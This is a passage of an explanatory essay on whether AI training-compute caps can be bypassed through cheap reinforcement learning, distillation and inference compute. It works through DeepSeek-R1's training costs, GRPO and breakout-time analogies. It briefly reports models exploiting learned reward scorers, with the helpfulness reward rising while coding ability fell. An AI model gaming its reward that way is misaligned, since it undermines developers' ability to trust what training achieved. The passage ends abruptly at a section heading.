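# Cheap reinforcement-learning post-training and inference compute as routes around training caps

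## How a reasoning model is made and what a training cap counts

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence model. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps, often as the core of an agreement between the United States and China, to slow or halt work on systems that might escape human control or help people build weapons. Much of the thinking behind caps dates from years when nearly all training computation went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have drawn a growing part of their models' ability from what happens after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Developers also let the model compute for longer each time someone uses it. Models built this way are called reasoning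 models because they write out a long chain of working before they answer.

### From pretraining to use

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one such model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. Better models have long since overtaken it, but it is a convenient example because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) gives the chip hours for each stage of its training.

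In pretraining, the training program runs text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. DeepSeek did this with 14.8 trillion tokens. Its model has 671 billion parameters, but a routing mechanism sends each token through only about 37 billion of them, and the compute required depends on these active parameters. Pretraining took a little under two months on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

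DeepSeek then trained the model briefly on longer passages, so that it could handle up to 128,000 tokens, and went on to post-training. This included fine-tuning, which repeats the next-token procedure on a much smaller set of good example answers. It also included reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several attempts at a task, known as rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more likely in future. DeepSeek also used some distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, to transfer reasoning skills from a model in its R1 series.

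| Stage of DeepSeek-V3's training | H800 chip hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | about 96% |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | about 4% |
| Post-training | 5,000 | about 0.2% |

By these figures, a limit on pretraining alone would have covered almost everything DeepSeek spent on V3. But the figures include only V3's official training and leave out earlier research and trial runs. V3 is also not a reasoning model. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on the same base model and trained it with reinforcement learning for much longer.

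Running a model after training also takes computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes the pipeline as pretraining, then post-training, then deployment on a vast number of tasks. Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than adjust it. A user can use more of it by letting the model reason for longer or by asking for many attempts and keeping the best. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024, it published two charts of scores on a hard mathematics contest. The score rose with the amount of reinforcement learning in one chart and with the inference compute used on the problems in the other. Ord also points out that developers can use inference compute during training, for example by having a model reason at length to produce material for the next model to learn from. Training a model and running it are therefore less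 separate than the pipeline suggests.

### Two rules of thumb for the arithmetic

The unit in which people count training computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two approximations cover most of what follows, and both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

- training costs about 6 × parameters × tokens;
- generation costs about 2 × parameters for each token.

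To run one token through the model, called a forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because the chip has to compute corrections with respect to both the parameters and the inputs. The backward pass therefore adds about four operations per parameter, bringing the total for training to about six per parameter for each token.

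For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the training rule gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

By the generation rule, the model uses 2 × 37 × 10⁹, or about 7.4 × 10¹⁰, FLOP for each token it generates. A short reply of 500 tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and a reply with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes forty times as much. The model would have to generate about 44 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was pretrained on, to use as much compute as pretraining did. A popular service can reach that total, but a single user working on a single problem will not.

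Reinforcement learning uses both rules. The model generates rollouts, which takes 2 operations per parameter per token, and the algorithm then trains on them, which takes 6. If the developer trains on every rollout, the total is about 8, so a trillion tokens of rollouts with a model of V3's size would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 9% of the compute used to pretrain V3. The true figure is often somewhat higher. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the same forward and backward accounting to reinforcement learning and adds the other models that a run may need, such as a reward model that scores the rollouts.

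Both rules ignore the computation used by attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text. The formulas of Kaplan and colleagues imply that, in a standard model, attention takes as much computation as everything else combined once the text's length in tokens is about twelve times the width of the model's internal vectors. The omission hardly matters for ordinary pretraining, but it makes the rules underestimate the computation for very long chains of reasoning.

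The rules also count operations rather than time. During pretraining the text already exists, so the chips can process all the tokens of a passage at once. During generation the model has to produce each token before it can start the next. Chips that generate rollouts therefore tend to run at a smaller share of their peak speed (a lower utilisation), and the same number of FLOP takes more chip hours. An inspector could overestimate the computation in a reinforcement learning run from its chip hours alone, or underestimate its chip hours from the FLOP total alone.

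### Why computation became the thing to limit

Governments would presumably like to limit dangerous abilities, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that by the time a developer has trained and tested a dangerous model, containing it may be impossible. A developer can, however, calculate the computation for a training run before it starts. The developer chooses the number of parameters and the number of tokens, multiplies the two together and then by six, and so knows whether the run will exceed a cap.

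Computation also depends on physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make computation a good means for governments to regulate AI. Large-scale AI work is detectable, since it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Computation is excludable, because a government can keep hardware from someone far more easily than an algorithm or a dataset. It can be measured. And a handful of firms dominate several key steps in making the chips. *Taking control* (2023), an early policy paper in favour of national and global caps, concluded that a government could enforce a cap by monitoring a few major data centres.

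Counting chips gives an upper limit on how much training their owner can have done. MIRI calculates that 16 H100 chips would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. This implies that every chip runs continuously at nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is close to the worst case for a verifier. DeepSeek's own numbers imply about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip during V3's pretraining, and at that rate the same 16 chips would need almost six years. The pessimistic figure is the sensible one for a verifier, but the gap shows how much an assumption about utilisation can change an estimate.

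The remaining reason is that computation has roughly tracked ability. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, fell smoothly as a power law in the amount of computation. With model size and data in the right proportion, ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11%, and the pattern held over eight orders of magnitude. But loss is not the same as ability, and MIRI concedes that it means little until someone ties it to real-world performance. MIRI also concedes that the relation assumes fixed algorithms and data, while in practice both keep improving. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster.

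Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, models an agreement as an upper limit on training computation and acknowledges that such a limit would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would still bring progress. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), addresses this by adding legal prohibitions on dangerous AI research to FLOP limits and chip tracking.

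### Thresholds, caps and what goes into the total

Laws and proposals use FLOP figures either as thresholds, which trigger duties for developers, or as caps, which forbid training above the figure. The European Union's AI Act contains a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model passes this threshold, or who learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. These duties don't stop the training run. If a threshold is slightly misplaced, the result is some paperwork for a harmless model or a delay in scrutinizing a risky one. A misplaced cap is more serious because it either bans useful work or permits what it was meant to prevent.

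*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by the AI policy advocates Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, was an early concrete proposal for a global cap. Its main provision would ban developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. The draft also calls for emergency response plans, channels for whistleblowers, and negotiations on an international agency to enforce the treaty. MIRI's later draft sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3's pretraining run used more than three times that much.

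Any such limit needs a rule for which computation to count. A pretraining cap counts only pretraining, while a cumulative cap counts all stages of training. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act are the fullest official attempt at a cumulative rule. The Commission generally wants developers to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, whether in pretraining, fine-tuning or the generation of synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, since the developer needed the 100 to find the 10. By the same logic, rollouts that score badly and teach the model little would seem to count too. The Commission lets developers leave out tests that don't improve the model and synthetic data that anyone can download.

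Even this broad count covers only activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", in the Act's words, so it excludes the compute users later put into long reasoning. Ord explains that extending the count would be awkward because a training threshold classifies each model just once, as one that might be dangerous or one that is not. A limit that included inference would depend on what a particular user does with the model on a particular day, and governments would have to regulate uses as well as models.

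### Breakout time

An agreement between rivals also has to allow for cheating, so it matters how long cheating would take. The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control, where it commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, estimated it for Iran in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet from the final stretch of negotiations over the 2015 nuclear deal. Enriching enough natural uranium for one weapon takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges, each able to do up to one unit of work a year, so enrichment would have taken six to seven months. Starting from Iran's stock of uranium already enriched to 3.5% would have cut the time to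 three months.

The deal's negotiators limited both numbers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, they held Iran to 5,060 enriching centrifuges and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which lengthened the breakout time to about a year. A longer breakout time gives the other side more time to notice a violation and respond. Heinonen estimated that inspectors might need three months to confirm a concealed violation, which would leave little of a short breakout period for a response.

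The same division works for chips. The training time is the FLOP that the forbidden model still requires, divided by the number of chips times the speed each one sustains. A state with DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, running at DeepSeek's speed, would need about 54 days to repeat V3's pretraining from scratch. With ten times the chips, it would need between five and six days if the work divided perfectly, and a little longer in practice. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, proposes designing a pause around this quantity, with a target of two to three years. Under that proposal, the more capable the permitted models are, the fewer chips should be permitted, because a cheat could start from those models.

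A finished base model is thus like partly enriched uranium, in that most of the work is already done. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed for weapons-grade material. Pretraining took 96% of V3's chip hours. A state that may lawfully keep its base models has done the pretraining before it decides to cheat.

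The analogy is weaker in other respects. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts the uranium in a bomb at 25 kilograms, but nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous AI system requires. AI models also already help to build their successors, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium doesn't help to enrich the next one. Chips accumulate during an agreement, too, unless the agreement prevents it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which each side's computing power doubles every six months. In this model, a rival that starts six months behind needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it cheats on the first day, but less than six months if it waits two years before cheating. The Arms Control Association also stresses, in discussing Iran, that a breakout estimate measures capacity, not intent.

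Does a cap on pretraining still restrain AI development if much of a model's ability can come from reinforcement learning and inference compute, which the cap doesn't count? What would a cap that counted them look like? How quickly could a state with a given stock of chips break out of either cap?

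## What DeepSeek-R1 did and what it cost

DeepSeek-R1 started the argument over pretraining caps. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download, and its scores were close to those of OpenAI's o1. It needed no pretraining beyond that of DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since far surpassed it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in *Nature* in September 2025, describes how DeepSeek trained the model and discloses the chip hours.

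DeepSeek trained two models. R1-Zero was an experiment in which DeepSeek trained the V3 base model with reinforcement learning alone, skipping the usual fine-tuning on example answers. It reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. R1, the finished product, went through several more training stages to fix these problems.

### Group relative policy optimisation

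For both models DeepSeek used an algorithm from its own earlier work, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). "Policy" is the field's word for the model in training. One round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. The model generates a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
2. A program scores each answer by a fixed rule. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one and awards 1 or 0. In programming it runs the code against a set of tests. The model also earns reward for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer.
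3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely, within a limit.

The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage. For answer *i* in a group of *G* answers with scores *r*₁ to *r*_G, it is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*₁ … *r*_G) / standard deviation of *r*₁ … *r*_G.

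Suppose the model gives four answers and the program scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every score lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The algorithm makes the first and last answers more likely and the middle two less likely. The score doesn't identify which line of a wrong answer contained the mistake, so the algorithm applies the same advantage to every line.

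If only one of the four answers is right, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all four answers get the same score, none has an advantage over the others, and the model learns nothing from the question.

This is why the base model matters. On a question that a model solves 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If the model solves the question once in a thousand attempts, the chance is below 2%, and nearly all the computation is wasted. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, likewise explained that R1 needed a base as good as V3 because a strong base makes the early rewards less sparse.

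The limit in step 4 has two parts. The first uses a ratio, ρ, which is the probability of an answer under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The algorithm tries to increase the smaller of two quantities, ρ × *A* and the same product with ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, an answer with a positive advantage would bring no further gain once it had become 1.2 times as likely. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, a very loose limit. Guo and colleagues explain that a low value discards the learning signal from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable. The second part is a small penalty for differing from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

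GRPO's main attraction is that it needs less computation. The more common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. In DeepSeek's test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its default settings but came close after careful tuning. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because models learn to exploit such scorers and retraining the scorers takes more computation.

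### What the models gained

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students with 30 problems that year. The model's single-answer score, averaged over many attempts, rose from 15.6% before reinforcement learning to 77.9% after it. With majority voting, which uses the model's most common answer to each problem over many attempts, the score reached 86.7%. These figures are from the *Nature* paper; the January 2025 preprint gave 71.0% as the final single-answer score.

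The training took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Over the run, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had trained it on examples of long reasoning. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The model had learned, in part, to use more inference compute. On a set of 2024 competition problems, the finished R1 generated an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

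To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the V3 base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, some of them cleaned-up output from R1-Zero. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It had the resulting model answer a large set of questions, kept the correct answers, added ordinary assistant data, and fine-tuned the V3 base on these roughly 800,000 examples. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning tasks with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

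| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |

V3 here is the finished assistant, whose post-training already included some reasoning data from an R1-series model. That explains why it scores 39.2% on AIME when the base scored 15.6%. The gains are very large in mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check an answer quickly, and small in practical software engineering. Guo and colleagues attribute the small gain to slow evaluation, which kept them from applying much reinforcement learning to such tasks. For writing and other tasks that no reliable rule can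 score, they relied on human-annotated examples and kept reinforcement learning short. In the last stage of R1 they used the helpfulness scorer for only 400 steps, because with longer training the model's reward kept rising while its programming got worse.

Some of the test problems may have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek removed text that matched them but conceded that its filter could not catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a cleaner test because it took place after R1's training. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of its 15 problems, compared with 3.3 for V3, so leakage cannot explain most of the improvement.

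### How DeepSeek arrived at $294,000

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours and R1 on the same number for about 80. (The paper's supplement has the chip count as "64*8", and some copies lose the asterisk and show 648.) Multiplying chips by hours, adding the time for creating the fine-tuning data, and assuming a rental price of $2 per chip hour gives the total:

| Stage | H800 chip hours | Cost |
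|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Press accounts sometimes misreported R1's training time. A Reuters story on CTV News put it at 80 hours in all, but 80 hours on 512 chips would have cost only $82,000. Most of the money went into training R1-Zero, which supplied material for R1's first fine-tuning.

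V3 had taken about 2.8 million chip hours, so turning its base model into R1 took about 5% as much chip time.

### From chip hours to FLOP

A training cap counts FLOP, and DeepSeek did not publish a FLOP figure for R1. One way to estimate it is to assume that the chips worked as fast as they had during V3's pretraining, at about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

147,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

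That is about 5.5% of V3's pretraining compute. The estimate is almost certainly too high, because reinforcement learning uses chips less fully than pretraining does. If the chips ran at a third of their pretraining speed, the total would be about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or just under 2%.

Chips slow down mainly while generating rollouts. To produce a token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it does little arithmetic with each one before the next fetch. In pretraining, one fetch serves thousands of tokens. *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on scheduling such training, identifies memory speed rather than arithmetic speed as the main limit on rollouts. Generating many answers at once helps because they share each fetch, but the training algorithm fixes the number of answers. V3 is a partial exception because its attention mechanism saves memory but requires extra arithmetic. Epoch AI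 calculated that arithmetic becomes the limit for long texts.

Waiting for long answers slows training for any model. Some answers run to tens of thousands of tokens while most finish early, and in the simplest set-up the next adjustment to the model cannot begin until the last answer is complete. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured a chip that finished first and then sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. On another workload, *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that chips spent half their time waiting for the slowest. In the runs *BatchGen* (2026) examined, the last eight or fewer answers took 30% to 80% of the generation time. Generation is usually the longest part of each training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements that put its share at about 70%, 85% and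 over 90%, though the paper's own tests gave 49% to 58%.

To counter this, DeepSeek had the model draft several tokens ahead, which shortened the wait for the longest answers, and checked finished answers while others were still in progress. Its published settings still imply that its chips ran very slowly. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps used 512 answers each, or 5.3 million in total. Epoch AI read an average length of about 4,000 tokens off the preprint's charts, but answers grew longer late in the run, so an average of 4,000 to 8,000 is reasonable. At 8 operations per active parameter for each token, this comes to between 6 × 10²¹ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, perhaps twice as much with attention included. At V3's pretraining speed, R1-Zero's chip hours would have allowed 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Unless DeepSeek generated many answers that it did not report, its chips ran at between a twentieth and a fifth of their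 pretraining speed, so the assumption of a third was generous.

The timing supports this. DeepSeek generated answers in batches of 8,192, each enough for 16 training steps. That makes 650 batches in 198 hours, or one every 18 minutes. Epoch AI put the speed of DeepSeek's public service at around 50 tokens per second per request. At that speed, an answer of the maximum length takes 11 minutes under the 32,768-token limit that applied for most of the run, and 22 minutes under the doubled limit at the end. A few very long answers could therefore account for most of the elapsed time.

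Soon after R1's release, before DeepSeek disclosed any of this, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and that everything between the V3 base and R1 cost about $1 million. It assumed that each step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, as in an earlier DeepSeek project, and called this assumption its largest source of uncertainty. The true total number of answers per step was 128 times smaller. Epoch AI also thought it unrealistic that the chips had run at only around 5% of their peak speed, but the published settings imply between 1% and 5%. The two errors partly cancelled in the dollar estimate, which was about 3.4 times too high, but the FLOP estimate was off by a much larger factor.

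For a cap, the exact compute used to train R1 matters less than its size relative to pretraining. Even at the highest estimate, including R1's training would raise the cumulative total only from 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3's pretraining to about 3.5 × 10²⁴. Any cumulative cap with a little room above V3 would therefore have permitted R1 too. Later reinforcement learning runs have been much larger, so this ratio does not apply to reasoning models in general.

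### What the price leaves out

The largest omission from the $294,000 figure is the base model, V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put DeepSeek's spending on V3 at roughly $6 million. By DeepSeek's own figures, V3 and R1's training together come to about 2.9 million chip hours and $5.9 million.

Neither sum includes earlier research. Before training R1, DeepSeek tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips, an older Nvidia type, and did not include those hours in the price. Reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, had failed to bring meaningful gains, and their answers got longer but also more repetitive. The researchers also tried scoring each step of the reasoning and using a search method like the one behind the Go program AlphaGo, but gave up on both. The price also leaves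 out salaries, and the $2 is an assumed rent rather than what DeepSeek paid for its hardware.

A company developing a new training method should expect to pay for many failed experiments. A state that wants to repeat R1 can avoid most of them because DeepSeek published its method and the approaches that failed, but the state still needs a base model as strong as V3.

Some people have questioned whether DeepSeek reported its figures honestly. American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100 chips despite export controls, while Nvidia said that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. Epoch AI found underreporting implausible, at least for V3, whose stated chip hours were if anything high for a model of its design. Other companies' models may also have made an undisclosed contribution. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly believed that DeepSeek had trained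 R1 on outputs from OpenAI's systems. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, but acknowledged that the web data used to pretrain V3 contained AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought that replications by other laboratories showed that the recipe was good enough without such help.

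### Distillation and the need for a strong base or teacher

DeepSeek also used R1 to improve six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. It fine-tuned them on the same 800,000 or so examples, without reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6%, about seven points below R1 itself. The 70-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower, at 70.0%, so the quality of the starting model mattered as well as its size.

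This training took very little computation. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that comes to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain V3.

To test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science questions.

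| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every benchmark, by more than 25 points on AIME. The direct run used more than five million rollouts, compared with 800,000 examples for distillation. But this comparison leaves out what it took to train the teacher. R1's examples were the product of V3's pretraining and R1's reinforcement learning, so the smaller model could learn good reasoning from them without having to find it by trial and error.

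A developer thus needs either a base model good enough to succeed sometimes on its own or access to a model that already reasons well. DeepSeek suggests that V3 was a good base partly because its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Size is not the only factor. DeepSeek's general 7-billion-parameter model had failed, but Qwen2-Math-7B, a model of the same size that specialises in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for the ordinary assistant version. DeepSeek also warns in the supplement that distillation has limits, and that developers may still need stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs to go beyond the best existing abilities.

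A pretraining cap that keeps all base models weak also limits what reinforcement learning can do with them. But if strong models are already available, a developer can obtain much of their reasoning ability with very little training of its own.

Within weeks, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed how little data and compute could improve a model's reasoning. The team collected reasoning and answers from a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, for a pool of 59,029 questions, then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning the assistant version of Qwen2.5-32B on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip hours, which would cost $14 at the price DeepSeek assumed. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

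A simple trick applied while the model was answering raised the score further, to 56.7%. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the program suppressed the stop marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to correct a mistake. The benefit levelled off after about six repetitions. The contest has only 30 problems, so the trick added just two correct answers, and the exact size of its benefit is uncertain. The gain from fine-tuning is too large to be due to chance.

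The $14 figure leaves out even more than DeepSeek's $294,000. It excludes the cost of pretraining Qwen, developing Gemini, generating 59,029 answers and choosing among them. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead picked 1,000 examples at random or by length alone, AIME scores were about 30% lower on average. Their model also remained well behind DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which had learned from 800 times as many examples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version, s1.1, replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's. This meant that the teacher, like Qwen, was a model anyone could download.

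## Two opposed views of a cap on pretraining

R1 supports two opposite lessons about caps. First, a developer can make a base model a far better reasoner with about 5% more chip time, none of which a pretraining cap would count. Second, R1 needed a strong base model, V3. If all reasoning models do, a government that limits base models also limits whatever developers build on them.

### The case that the cap misses the routes that matter

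Ord wrote in 2025, when unnamed employees at the leading laboratories were telling reporters that pretraining beyond the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, had brought only modest gains. He thought the laboratories might be running out of good text. Meanwhile, o1 was improving through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

A government sets a threshold, such as the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP, to separate the few models that might be dangerous from the many that are not, so that it can leave the rest alone. Ord argues that this works only if a model below the threshold stays weaker than those above it, however people use it, and that inference compute breaks this condition. By his rough conversion rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, could perform like one trained with 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit, if the user used ten thousand times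 the normal inference compute on a task.

Ord points out that a user can spend 100,000 times the normal amount on a few important problems and run everything else as usual, even though nobody could afford to multiply the cost of every task by ten thousand. That matters for an agreement between states, since a state that cheats may care about only a few problems. Inference is also harder to detect than a large training run, because a developer can spread it over many sites. A large training run works best with all its chips in one data centre, which may need its own power plant.

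The main limitation Ord saw was that many techniques for using more inference compute reach a plateau, beyond which more compute achieves nothing, and researchers need a lot of time to get past it. A state that simply ran an old model with 100,000 times as much inference compute might waste most of it. He expected the plateaus to move to higher levels of compute, because OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

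His scenario also has some advantages for a regulator. If each task takes a hundred times the compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a new model would have less effect on the world at first. Stealing a model would be less worthwhile too, since the thief would still have to pay to run it. Thresholds would fail, but dangerous abilities would spread more slowly than if they came from pretraining and were cheap to use.

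This consolation no longer holds if laboratories use the extra inference inside training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which let it choose better moves than the network could alone. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices directly. The improved network made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

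A laboratory could try the same with a language model by letting it reason at length, training the next version to reach the same answers quickly, and repeating. Ord thinks this might produce explosive growth in ability. If the laboratory did it all in post-training, none of the computation would count toward a pretraining cap. If it instead used the long reasoning as pretraining text, the pretraining run would count toward the cap, but the computation that produced the text would not.

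*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes a legal argument from the same premise. Pretraining had been unusually easy to regulate. It needed scarce chips and energy, which governments could track. Scaling laws, the regular relations between computation and loss, let them predict roughly what the next model could do. Only a few rich companies could afford pretraining, so the rules could exempt everyone else. Nearly every major law or draft on advanced AI therefore relied on the assumption that progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs.

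Caputo uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the highest ability a developer can reach by scaling pretraining alone with the available resources. The supply of data might set this limit. He cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text. Leading models at the time already used around 15 trillion, and companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. Once developers reach the frontier, he expects them to look for progress in many directions. More companies would then produce leading models, and a regulator could no longer rely on knowing who they were.

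The AI Act shows the difficulty. The European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities, whatever its training compute, and exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that it poses such risk. But the Commission can't test every model, so Caputo expected the compute threshold to decide most classifications in practice. He also thought that lawyers would have to stretch the Act's phrase about the cumulative compute used for training "quite far" to cover reasoning models. The Commission's guidelines have since partly addressed his concern, though they still don't count compute used for inference after release.

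President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but Caputo still considers the threshold a likely model for future rules. He also includes American export controls on chips among the policies that rest on pretraining. That part of the argument seems weaker, because reinforcement learning and inference also need chips. A shortage of chips will limit a country however it uses them, even if a threshold on individual training runs is no longer very informative.

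Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), identify four ways in which a capable model can stay below a threshold:

- **Fine-tuning.** The developer improves an existing model with a small amount of further training.
- **Reusing a model.** The developer uses one trained model to help train another, as in distillation.
- **Expanding a model.** The developer enlarges a trained model and continues from there, instead of training a large one from scratch.
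- **Extra inference.** The developer trains a model with less computation and makes up the difference when running it.

All of these routes except extra inference involve training that builds on an earlier model. A rule that added the earlier model's computation to the new one's total could in principle cover them, though enforcing it would require a record of where each model came from. The rule would not cover extra inference.

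### The case that pretraining sets the ceiling

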